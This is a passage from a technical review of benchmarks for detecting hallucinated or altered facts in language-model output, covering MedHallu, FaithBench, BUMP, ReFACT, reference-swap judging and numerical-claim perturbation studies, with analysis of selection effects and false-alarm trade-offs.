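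All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a Stanford web page on a 2,000-item version of the test, lists results for 13 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models have little room left to improve. It does not divide the results by tier, so it does not show whether the hard errors are still harder for 2026 models to detect. The ranking of general and medically trained models may also have changed. General models did better on *MedHallu*, but Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, found the reverse across 30 medical benchmarks.

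### The decline that grading creates

Suppose that all errors are equally hard, and that each one has a 40% chance of fooling any given model, independently of the others. Sorting 1,000 such errors by the number of graders they fool would give these results:

| Tier | Number of errors | Share that fool a given grader | Share that fool a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded (fool no grader) | 216 | 0% | 40% |
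| Easy (fool one) | 432 | 33% | 40% |
| Medium (fool two) | 288 | 67% | 40% |
| Hard (fool all three) | 64 | 100% | 40% |

The graders' miss rate seems to rise steadily from 33% to 100%, even though all the errors are equally hard. This happens because the tiers only record which errors happened to fool the graders. A new model does equally well on all three tiers. A decline is therefore informative only for models that did not do the grading, and it shows that those models and the graders find the same errors hard.

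The graders in *MedHallu* showed some of this effect. Between the easy and hard tiers, their closed-book F1 fell by 0.33 to 0.35. The drop averaged about 0.20 for the other 11 models, and only one, the medically trained Llama3-Med42-8B, fell as far as the graders. The effect is weaker than in the table partly because models chose between two answers when grading but judged a single answer when detecting. When the models had the abstract, the graders' F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.16, much like Llama-3.1-8B's and only slightly more than GPT-4o's. This makes sense if the abstract fills the gaps in knowledge that had misled each grader.

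So most of the decline for outside models seems to reflect shared difficulty. A smaller version of the benchmark, which has 1,000 questions, errors written by Gemma-2-9B and a partly different panel of graders, supports this. Qwen2.5-14B was not used to build that version, but its closed-book F1 still fell from 0.820 to 0.681 to 0.526.

The sizes of the tiers are further evidence that the graders tended to fail on the same questions. If the graders made mistakes independently and the easy and hard tiers were equally large, the medium tier would be at least 1.7 times as large as either. In *MedHallu*, all three tiers are about the same size. The easy tier also includes failed attempts, but these would have to make up about two thirds of it to explain the sizes without shared mistakes.

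A specialised detector, MiniCheck, gives a weaker result. *Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author as *MedHallu*, tested it on the false answers. The average probability it gave that the abstract supported an answer was 0.303 for easy errors, 0.379 for medium and 0.391 for hard. The medium and hard tiers barely differ, and all three averages are below MiniCheck's usual threshold of 0.5. Scores for ordinary wrong answers, which a language model had produced when trying to answer the questions, fell slightly from 0.282 to 0.248 as the tier got harder. The rise for the false answers therefore seems to come from the answers themselves rather than from harder questions or abstracts.

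In research on other language tasks, removing the test items that were easy for one model generally lowered scores, but it lowered the scores of the model used for filtering more than the others'. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested 18 models on the items that remained after this filtering. On one three-way entailment task, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that selected its items.

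They also found that filtering with stronger models left more items on which human annotators had disagreed. A mislabeled item can look extremely hard because every model that judges it correctly is marked wrong. In the example above, suppose that 30 of the 1,000 supposed errors were really correct answers and that all three graders preferred them. These answers would make up about a third of the hard tier. In *MedHallu*, where roughly a third of all errors are hard, the same proportion of bad labels (300 in 10,000) would make up only about 9% of the hard tier.

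Some bad labels are likely in any large collection. When Valjakka and colleagues had two people label 300 short answers for truth, the two agreed strongly but imperfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81), and automated labels agreed with the human ones substantially less. The entailment check in *MedHallu* can also miss bad labels, because it rejects a supposedly false answer only if that answer and the true one imply each other. A correct but incomplete answer can therefore pass, since the true answer implies it but it does not imply the true answer. The second check, by Llama-3.1, may catch some of these.

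### Are harder errors closer to the truth?

*MedHallu* also claims that errors are harder to detect when they are closer in meaning to the true answer. To test this, it generated 50 false answers for each question, including ones that had failed the checks, and grouped those that implied each other. In nearly every group, either all the answers fooled the detecting models or none did, which suggests that meaning mattered more than wording.

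The next step was to measure how close each group was to the true answer. Two of the three measures use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and the third counts shared words.

| Measure | Groups that fooled the models | Groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings (higher is closer) | 0.715 | 0.696 |
| Euclidean distance between embeddings (lower is closer) | 0.714 | 0.750 |
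| Word overlap, ROUGE-1 (higher is closer) | 0.358 | 0.319 |

All three differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance (each p < 0.005), so closeness only weakly predicts which errors fool a model.

The published example suggests another explanation, which is that whether a false answer fools the models depends on whether its reason makes sense. The question is whether a well-differentiated small liver cancer is clinically an early cancer, and the true answer is no. In one group that fooled the models, the false answers were yes, because such tumours are smaller and less often have a fibrous capsule. In a group that did not fool them, the answers were also yes, but the reason given was the tumour's "high histological grade". Well-differentiated tumours are low-grade, so that reason is implausible on its face.

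This analysis compares groups of candidates rather than the final tiers, so it doesn't show that the hard tier is closer to the truth than the easy tier. The fallback rule makes that less likely by putting the closest of the failed candidates into the easy tier. Some of those candidates may have failed because they meant the same as the true answer, and so would not be errors. *MedHallu* does not report how many easy errors came from the fallback.

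### Selecting texts on which detectors disagree

Disagreement between detectors can also be used to identify difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors on summaries of the same passages by ten language models. The detectors were two entailment-based classifiers from Google, a specialised detector from Vectara, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. Bao and colleagues kept passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten, then removed unsuitable passages, which left 660 summaries for human annotators to label.

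This rule largely determines how well the five detectors used for selection can do. If they split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. On a collection made up only of such splits, their average accuracy would be between 40% and 60%, however good they were on ordinary text.

The five detectors averaged about 51% balanced accuracy on the final benchmark. Seven others, which had no part in the selection, averaged about 54%, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 58%. If the selection had captured only weaknesses specific to the five detectors, the other seven should have done much better. Four of the seven are closely related to the original five, but the other three, all versions of MiniCheck, scored only 50% to 55%.

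Doubtful labels could account for some of this shared difficulty. Annotators could mark a passage as "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it, but the scoring counted questionable summaries as hallucinated. Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) was 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 when the questionable class was included. Before the annotators discussed their labels, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

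*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported much higher scores on the same benchmark. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% with a prompting method called FaithJudge, compared with 56% in the original test, and the reasoning model o3-mini-high reached 84%. The set-ups differ too much to attribute the improvement to the prompt alone, but judges can clearly score well above 50% on these summaries.

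## Swapped names and other single-word changes

The summaries in FaithBench differ in length, style and number of errors, so they can't show how much a single small error affects a detector. Researchers can measure that effect with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ by only one edit. The smallest edits replace one word or phrase, such as a name.

### Why one wrong word barely moves a score

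*BUMP* (Ma, Cao et al., 2022) gives an example based on a newspaper article about the footballer Aaron Cresswell, whom two clubs wanted to sign. Premier League clubs must have eight "homegrown" players in their squads, and the correct summary ends with the statement that both clubs are mindful of boosting their quota of homegrown players. The flawed version replaces "homegrown" with "foreign", which reverses the point of the sentence.

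The edit changes one of the summary's 44 words. If a detector gives each word a support score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores, the edit can lower the average by at most 1/44, or about 2 percentage points. ROUGE-2, which counts how many pairs of neighbouring words also occur in the source, can lose at most two pairs out of about 43.

The scores of correct summaries of different articles can easily differ by more than a single-word edit changes a score, since some summaries copy their article's wording and others paraphrase it. Suppose correct summaries score between 0.70 and 0.90, and an edit that introduces an error lowers one summary's score from 0.85 to 0.83. Any threshold high enough to catch the error would also flag many correct summaries.

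Checking each sentence separately and reporting the lowest score avoids most of this dilution, but the detector must still identify one wrong word in a sentence with ten correct ones. Ma and colleagues show how three detectors scored the Cresswell pair. Two gave the flawed version a lower score, but FactCC, an entailment classifier, did not.

### Ranking a pair and spotting an error alone

BUMP contains 889 minimal pairs. Paid online workers made each pair by adding one error to a published summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article. For 693 pairs, the workers had to make a specified type of error, and for the other 196 they could make any error. Ma and colleagues checked all the edits and relabelled those that did not match the requested type.

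They then tested 12 detectors, none of them a language model acting as a judge, using two measures. The first, consistency, is the share of pairs in which the flawed summary gets the lower score. It is the same as paired discrimination except that a tie counts as a failure. The second, AUROC, also compares flawed summaries with correct summaries of other articles.

| Detector | How it works | Consistency | AUROC |
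|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Measures how probable a language model finds the summary, given the article | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval | Asks questions based on the summary and checks the answers against the article | 84.0% | 0.72 |
| SummaC | Checks entailment sentence by sentence | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 | Counts shared pairs of neighbouring words | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| FactCC | Classifies entailment | 59.5% | 0.57 |

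(These figures are for the 693 pairs with a required type of error.)

BARTScore ranked the two versions correctly in 92% of pairs, but it was only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.60) at telling flawed summaries from correct ones across different articles. In the bell-curve model described earlier, that AUROC means the error lowers the score by about a third of a standard deviation of the correct summaries' scores. The drop is small but very consistent, so it is easy to detect when the correct version is available for comparison, but otherwise hard to distinguish from the differences in score between articles.

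Most AUROC values on BUMP were between 0.50 and 0.70. On QAGS-C, an older collection of machine-written summaries of articles from the same news sources, most were between 0.70 and 0.84. Ma and colleagues conclude that human-written errors are harder to detect than machine-written ones.

But this comparison also changes other things. Machine-written summaries can contain several errors, and they also differ from one another in other ways. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some published summaries were already unfaithful to their articles. This lowers AUROC, because some summaries that count as correct deserve a low score, but it affects consistency less because each edit still adds an error. The results therefore show that single small edits are hard to detect, but not that people write subtler errors than machines do.

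### Errors made from the source's own words

An intrinsic error misplaces information that is already in the source, while an extrinsic error adds information that the source doesn't contain. BUMP applies this distinction to wrong predicates (what happened), wrong entities (who or what was involved) and wrong circumstances (when, where or for how long), which gives six types. The seventh type is a coreference error, in which a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing.

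Similar categories are still in use. *InFi-Check* (2026), a paper on fine-grained fact-checking, gives an example of an entity swap that changes an actress's last stage role from *My Fair Lady* to *Bless This House*, and classes the swap as intrinsic.

Ma and colleagues found that intrinsic errors were generally harder to detect, probably because their words can be found in the article. The results by type for the 693 pairs were:

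| Type of error | Pairs | Consistency, BARTScore | Consistency, QAFactEval | Consistency, ROUGE-2 | AUROC, QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | 116 | 96.6% | 79.3% | 51.7% | 0.67 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 76 | 94.7% | 86.8% | 63.2% | 0.74 |
| Entity, intrinsic | 128 | 93.0% | 91.4% | 65.6% | 0.78 |
| Entity, extrinsic | 115 | 97.4% | 90.4% | 86.1% | 0.78 |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 82 | 85.4% | 81.7% | 51.2% | 0.71 |
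| Circumstance, extrinsic | 78 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 79.5% | 0.74 |
| Coreference | 98 | 86.7% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 0.58 |

The differences between detectors support this explanation. ROUGE-2's consistency fell from 78% on extrinsic errors to 57% on intrinsic ones, and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, fell from 76% to 52%. BARTScore, which uses the whole article to score each word, fell by only one point. If intrinsic errors were simply smaller mistakes, all the detectors should have done worse on them.

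The gap is much smaller in AUROC. QAFactEval scored 0.76 on extrinsic errors and 0.72 on intrinsic ones, and three of the 12 detectors did slightly better on intrinsic errors. The origin of the wrong word therefore affects detectors that count words much more than it affects those that compare meanings.

Swapped names and nouns were also the easiest errors for QAFactEval to detect. This fits its method, because the answers to its questions are mostly names and other nouns. Coreference errors were by far the hardest. A wrong pronoun, such as a misplaced "she", is a common word that fits almost anywhere, and checking it means working out whom it refers to.

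Detection may also depend on how well the new word fits its context. One summary says that thieves entered a building through its "communal elevator shaft". One worker replaced the elevator shaft with a staircase, and nine of the 12 detectors scored that version lower. Another worker changed "communal" to "private", and only four detectors scored that version lower. To identify "private" as an error, a detector has to connect it with the statement in the article that several businesses use the lift.

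Ma and colleagues picked such examples to show how hard the workers' freely chosen errors could be to detect. On average, these errors were only slightly harder to detect than the required ones. QAFactEval's AUROC was 0.71 for freely chosen errors and 0.72 for required ones, and the AUROC of Q², a similar detector, was 0.61 and 0.64.

### Judges that give both versions the same score

Language models can use far more context than the detectors in BUMP, but early language-model judges often gave a correct answer and its flawed version the same score. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) planted errors in long answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, including 87 entity swaps such as "London" for "Poland". GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the flawed versions, and graduate students checked them.

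GPT-4-Turbo then scored each answer closed-book. Doddapaneni and colleagues recorded how often the score stayed the same after an edit. They also tested edits that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases.

| Instruction to the judge | Same score after an entity swap | Same score after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 67% | 83% |
| Give an explanation and a score | 51% | 71% |
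| Follow a scoring guide | 67% | 96% |
| Judge only a named quality, such as hallucination | 66% | 96% |
| Judge a named quality with a scoring guide | 69% | 97% |

The judge seems to distinguish swaps from harmless edits better with a scoring guide than when asked for an explanation. It caught the most swaps when asked for an explanation, lowering its score for about half of them, but it also changed its score after 29% of the harmless edits. With a scoring guide, it caught 33% of the swaps and changed its score after 4% of the harmless edits. If score changes after harmless edits count as false alarms, d′ is about 0.5 with an explanation and 1.3 with a scoring guide.

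This suggests that the guide made the judge more cautious without making it worse at recognising errors, although Doddapaneni and colleagues present the simpler prompts as the better ones for scoring single answers. The calculation is rough because the harmless edits came from all kinds of tasks, not only factual questions. The prompts with a guide also used a scale of only 1 to 3, where a small error may not lower the score by a whole point. Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the error but the score did not change.

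GPT-4-Turbo caught more entity swaps when it saw each correct answer alongside its flawed copy. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, without giving an explanation, and chose the correct answer both times for 51 of the 87 swaps (59%). When it scored answers singly, also without an explanation, it caught 33%. It never chose the flawed answer both times. In the other 36 cases, it either accepted both answers or changed its verdict when the order changed.

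With the correct answer as a reference, the judge gave a perfect score to only 11% of all answers with factual errors, but it also withheld a perfect score from 37% of harmless rewordings. Llama-3-70B missed only 1% of the factual errors but withheld a perfect score from 87% of the harmless rewordings.

### Why comparing answers seemed to make GPT-4o worse

Comparison appeared to have the opposite effect on scientific answers. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, started with highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a Reddit forum where people with scientific training answer questions. They planted errors in several steps:

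1. Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model, extracted factual statements from an answer.
2. For a replacement, it chose a technical term that a layperson would find hard to check, found other mentions of the same thing, and proposed a wrong term for them. In the published example, "your DNA" becomes "your RNA" in a remark about copying errors in cells.
3. An entailment classifier rejected replacements that were only synonyms.
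4. For a negation, the model reversed the meaning of a sentence instead.
5. Human annotators kept flawed answers that were coherent, relevant and wrong. Slightly more than half passed in a test batch.

The final benchmark has 474 replacements and 527 negations. In the independent test, a model judged whether a single answer was entirely correct. In the comparative test, it was given the correct and flawed versions together and had to choose the correct one. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.67 in the independent test and 0.53 in the comparative one. Wang and colleagues suggest that models compare answers superficially or give too much weight to how well the text reads.

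The fall in F1 exaggerates the difference, though. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 67% to 60%, and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 65% to 71% even though its F1 dropped from 0.63 to 0.48. The two tests seem to calculate F1 differently. The independent test uses the F1 for flawed answers alone, while the comparative test appears to average F1 over the possible choices, so a judge that strongly favours one position gets a much lower score.

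GPT-4o's precision of 0.73, recall of 0.59 and F1 of 0.53 in the comparative test fit this pattern. If the correct answer came first half the time, a judge that chose the same position in about seven of eight cases would get almost exactly these averages. The averages can't prove that GPT-4o did this, but Doddapaneni and colleagues also saw verdicts change with the order of the answers.

The result is poor even on accuracy alone. If GPT-4o had rated each answer separately, as well as it did in the independent test, and chosen the higher-rated one, it should have been right about 73% of the time (assuming bell curves of equal width and independent mistakes). The direct comparison seems to have kept it from using some of its ability to detect errors.

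Finding the error was harder still. GPT-4o marked the right place for 47% of the replacements and 66% of the negations. The comparison favours negations, because it only had to mark the whole sentence for those, whereas a replacement could be a single term. Around 61% of the wrong guesses about replacements that Wang and colleagues analysed pointed to something unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term. Even when shown where the wrong terms had been, GPT-4o restored the exact original wording in only 28% of cases. Some of its other suggestions may have been acceptable synonyms, but the low figure suggests that it often could not supply the right term.

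### Newer models and errors they cannot repair

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested models newer than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o on a related task, repairing flawed answers. They used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, many about programming, mathematics or logic. One of the four kinds of error is an entity swap, such as telling a programmer to import numpy instead of pandas. The others reverse cause and effect, reverse a logical condition or remove an essential detail.

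When asked to improve a flawed answer, with no hint about what was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the errors. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 43%. Both figures are averages over all four kinds of error, and Gemini 3 Flash had written the errors it was repairing, which may have made them easier to recognise. Still, a model that repairs most planted errors must be able to detect many of them, at least when rewriting the text.

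Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at errors that a model repaired only after feedback simulating a user's complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the repaired answer against a revision that still contained the error. It preferred the repaired answer in 81% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but in only 55% when Gemini 3 Flash had written them.

Part of that gap comes from selection, as in *MedHallu*. An error that Gemini 3 Flash could not repair without help is likely to be hard for a related model to recognise. The two revisions also differ in style, organisation and detail, so the judge can prefer the flawed one for reasons unrelated to the error.

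### When the source contradicts what the judge believes

A judge's own knowledge helps it recognise a wrong name when it has no source, but can interfere with its judgement when it has one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and telling judges to grade by the reference they were given.

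For each question they prepared two references, the original and a swapped one, and a one-sentence answer to match each. This makes four combinations. Take a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, where the original answer is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell:

| Reference supplied | Answer to grade | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
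| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

All four verdicts should be easy, because the judge only has to check whether the names match. Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four sets of questions. Random swaps used another answer of the same broad type, such as any person's name. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as another goalkeeper. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the judges lost when the reference was swapped.

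| Judge | Science questions, random swap | Science questions, plausible swap | General questions, random swap | General questions, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

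(The science questions come from the SciQ collection and the general ones from NaturalQuestions-Open.)

Random swaps did more harm than plausible ones, probably because they contradict the judge's knowledge more obviously. Further tests support the idea that this knowledge causes the errors. When Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's own answer as the new reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, and larger when the swapped name was famous.

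Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable. Larger size alone did not solve it, but their results for reasoning models are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. GPT-5 was almost unaffected on all four sets of questions, and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which reasons at length before it answers, lost much less accuracy than the ordinary version. Reasoning did not always help, since the thinking version of the smaller Qwen3-4B still lost 40 points on science questions with random swaps.

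Better instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. When Lee and colleagues told it to rely solely on the reference, its loss on science questions with random swaps fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. In the *Jungle Book* example, the judge writes in its reasoning that the reference is wrong, then rejects the answer that matches it.

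When a detector checks text against a source, this conflict can cause false alarms or missed errors. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference, the equivalent of flagging text that its source supports. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B rejected only 7% of those answers, but it accepted 76% of the answers that contradicted the reference and agreed with general knowledge. It would miss an error that replaces a surprising fact in the source with the familiar one.

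Most benchmarks plant errors by changing a true name to a false one, so both the source and the judge's own knowledge contradict them. GPT-4o rejected 97% to 100% of the swapped answers when it had the original reference. A high detection rate on such errors is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would handle a novel, a company's internal records or a news report more recent than its training data. When the references for science questions were randomly swapped, so that the familiar answer was wrong according to the reference, Qwen2.5-72B detected 23% of the errors, Llama-3.3-70B 42% and GPT-5 92%.

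## Altered numbers and dates

Unlike a wrong name, a wrong number can be close to the right one, so detectors might miss more errors as the false figure approaches the true one. Number errors are also common outside benchmarks. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and found that 79 fixed a number.

### When a different number is not an error

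Suppose a source says that a song spent 29 weeks in the charts and sold 4.98 million copies. A text can depart from these figures in three ways:

- It can give a different value, such as "28 weeks", which is an error.
- It can round, as in "about 5 million copies", which is fine.
- It can give the same value in another form, such as "twenty-nine weeks", "203 days" or "between 25 and 30 weeks". These are all true, although the last is vaguer.

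A detector that flags every difference will reject the second and third kinds, while one that ignores small differences will accept "28 weeks". No fixed percentage cutoff can separate correct figures from wrong ones. "About 5 million" is 0.4% away from the source and correct, while "4.97 million" is only 0.2% away but wrong, because it is stated more precisely. A better rule is to round the source figure to the claim's precision before comparing them.

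Language models do not reliably accept minor rounding when they check numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B judged claims about numerical tables and often called them false if they involved any rounding. The researchers had to change its prompt to allow minor rounding. Rounding also led to most of the "false" verdicts from a second judge, a Qwen3 model.

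Checkers that tolerate small numerical differences can also miss subtle errors. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested a program that uses fixed rules to check research claims against recorded results. The program caught all 553 planted faults, while a language model caught 62% and one with a calculator caught 58%. But when the program ignored differences of up to 0.01, the smallest step in the displayed figures, it missed 12 of 18 errors of that size. With a tolerance of 0.02, it missed all 18.

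### Six ways to change a number

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested how language models handle harmless and harmful changes to the numbers in claims. They took 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims with evidence from fact-checking sites, rewrote the numbers in six ways, and checked the results by hand. Three of the six changes have a version that keeps a true claim true.

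| Change | Version that keeps the claim true | Version that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Words for digits | "12" becomes "twelve" | The number rises by 10%, then appears in words |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars" | The number is multiplied by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, then rounded |
| Range | "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" |
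| Random number | None | "100,000" becomes "423,823" |
| Minus sign | None | "4%" becomes "-4%" |
| Masking | None | "100,000" becomes "######" |

Each model read a claim with its evidence and answered true or false. Aarnes and Setty tried a prompt without examples, a prompt with one true and one false example, and, for two of the models, a prompt with a false example of each kind of change. These are some of the results without examples:

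| Model | Unaltered true claims flagged | Words, 10% higher | Approximation | Range | Random number | Minus sign | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 86% | 94% | 92% | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 84% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 73% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 47% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 69% | 88% | 82% | 91% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 59% | 78% | 80% | 85% | 43% | 16% |
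| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 57% | 68% | 75% | 79% | 25% | 11% |

(The first column shows false alarms, and the others show detection rates for claims that the change made false.)

Aarnes and Setty report these results as accuracy lost compared with unaltered true claims. The models lost 54 to 77 percentage points with masking and 13 to 60 with minus signs. With the 10% increase, results ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 11. This measure can mislead because it compares the share of true claims that a model accepts with the share of false claims that it rejects. A model that rejects claims readily can therefore seem to gain accuracy when the numbers change. GPT-5 seemed to gain 10 points on the 10% increase partly because it had rejected 24% of the true claims.

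The two largest losses are also weak evidence of how well models compare numbers. Models often treated the masking symbols as a placeholder and filled in the figure from the evidence, and they often treated the minus sign as a typo. A claim with a hidden number is arguably incomplete rather than false, and the prompt had no instructions for handling one.

Among the other four changes, the 10% increase was the hardest to detect for all 11 model versions. This could be because the error was smaller than most of the others, or because words are harder to compare with digits. Words alone did little harm, since ten of the 11 versions accepted true claims about equally often with the number in words or digits. That points to size, but the two explanations could also work together. (Some published examples show much larger jumps, such as 5,000,000 becoming "fifty million", so the 10% rule may not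 describe every claim.)

A model can accept a wrong number because it considers the difference minor. For example, one claim was that some states received more than $330,000 in federal aid per COVID-19 case, while the figure in the evidence was $300,000. The version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering called the claim "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". It rejected the claim when the prompt included examples of wrong numbers.

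Models can also miss a large gap. In another example, the claim was that about 34,000 veterans lacked health insurance because of a politician's decision, but the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. The reasoning version of Qwen3-32B generated nearly 7,000 tokens, in which "23,000" appeared 198 times, and its verdict was still wrong.

### Stricter prompts and false alarms

False alarms change the ranking of the models, most clearly for ranges:

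| Model and prompt | Wrong ranges flagged | Correct ranges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 93% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 82% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one true and one false example | 58% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 75% | 20% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more of the wrong ranges than any other model, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on ranges was about 69%, below GPT-4o mini's 77%.

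The two examples made Llama 3.3 70B flag less often, so it missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Its d′ for ranges fell only from about 1.5 to 1.3, which suggests that most of the drop in detection came from a higher threshold for flagging.

The prompt with examples of altered claims had the opposite effect on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, making it stricter. With numbers written as words, detection rose from 83% to 87%, but false alarms rose from 28% to 37%. The model's ability to tell wrong numbers from right ones did not improve, with d′ staying at about 1.5.

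### Training on altered numbers

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) used adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that tend to fool a model. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary claims and claims with the same six changes.

| Detector | Changed values flagged | Masked numbers flagged | Correct rewrites flagged |
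|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 90% | 17% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 20% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 81% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on unaltered claims | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after training on all six changes | 84% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on all six changes | 97% | 100% | 9% |

(The first column combines words, approximations, ranges and random numbers, weighted by the number of claims of each kind.)

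Training on unaltered claims left Qwen3-8B almost unable to detect wrong numbers, even though it accepted 96% of unaltered true claims and rejected 97% of unaltered false ones. It had probably learned to tell true claims from false ones by other differences, such as subject or wording, without comparing the numbers.

Training on altered claims worked much better than prompting because it both increased detection and reduced false alarms. Aarnes and Setty report average detection rates of 97.7% for the trained 8-billion-parameter model and 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, but masked numbers make up about a fifth of that average. Without masking and minus signs, the gap shrinks from 24 points to about 7. The smallest trained model beats GPT-5.4 Pro by 14 points on the full average. Without those alterations, it catches fewer errors than GPT-5.4 Pro but also raises fewer false alarms.

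The improvement carried over unevenly to kinds of change that Aarnes and Setty had left out of training:

| Change missing from training | Wrong versions flagged | Correct versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 95% | 34% |
| Approximation | 98% | 46% |
| Words for digits | 62% | 7% |
| Masking | 13% | None exist |

The model could usually detect wrong ranges and approximations without seeing any in training, but it also rejected many correct ones. Training it to reject wrong numbers apparently did not teach it which differences to accept. When numbers were written as words, it caught 62% of errors, down from 70% before any training.

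The improvement carried over to Spanish. Detection of altered claims rose from 74% to 97%, while false alarms on correct rewrites stayed at about 20%. The 74% figure is uncertain because the untrained model gave a usable verdict on only 175 of the 717 altered claims.

The benefit of training did not carry over to VitaminC, a collection in which the claim stays the same and a revision changes the number in the evidence. The trained model's accuracy there was 78%, while the untrained model's was 91%. The trained model accepted evidence of $24.9 million as support for a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". The two figures match when rounded, but $24.9 million is not more than $25 million. Aarnes and Setty concluded that the model was checking whether two numbers were approximately equal. A prompt that explained the mistake recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and training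 on both collections raised accuracy to 98% on each.

### Do closer numbers escape more often?

Aarnes and Setty also sorted their altered claims by the relative distance between the old and new numbers. Every version of Qwen3-8B here is the same model, before or after training on all six changes:

| Distance from the original number | Altered claims | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
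|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 399 | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| 10% to 25% | 345 | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 25% to 50% | 661 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| 50% to 100% | 513 | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| More than 100% | 503 | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The untrained model's error rate was about 12% for the altered numbers closest to the originals and 3% for the most distant, which supports the idea that closer numbers are harder to detect. Training helped most when the altered number differed from the original by less than 25%. A model that had only learned to recognise the style of altered claims would probably have improved at least as much on the more obvious changes.

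The decline may be steeper than these figures suggest. About 70% of the claims with changed values were false even before the change, so the model could reject them without detecting the change. If these claims made up 70% of every row and the untrained model rejected 96% of them at every distance, its detection rate for claims that had been true would fall from 98% in the most distant group to about 69% in the closest. This estimate is rough because the actual mixture in each row could differ.

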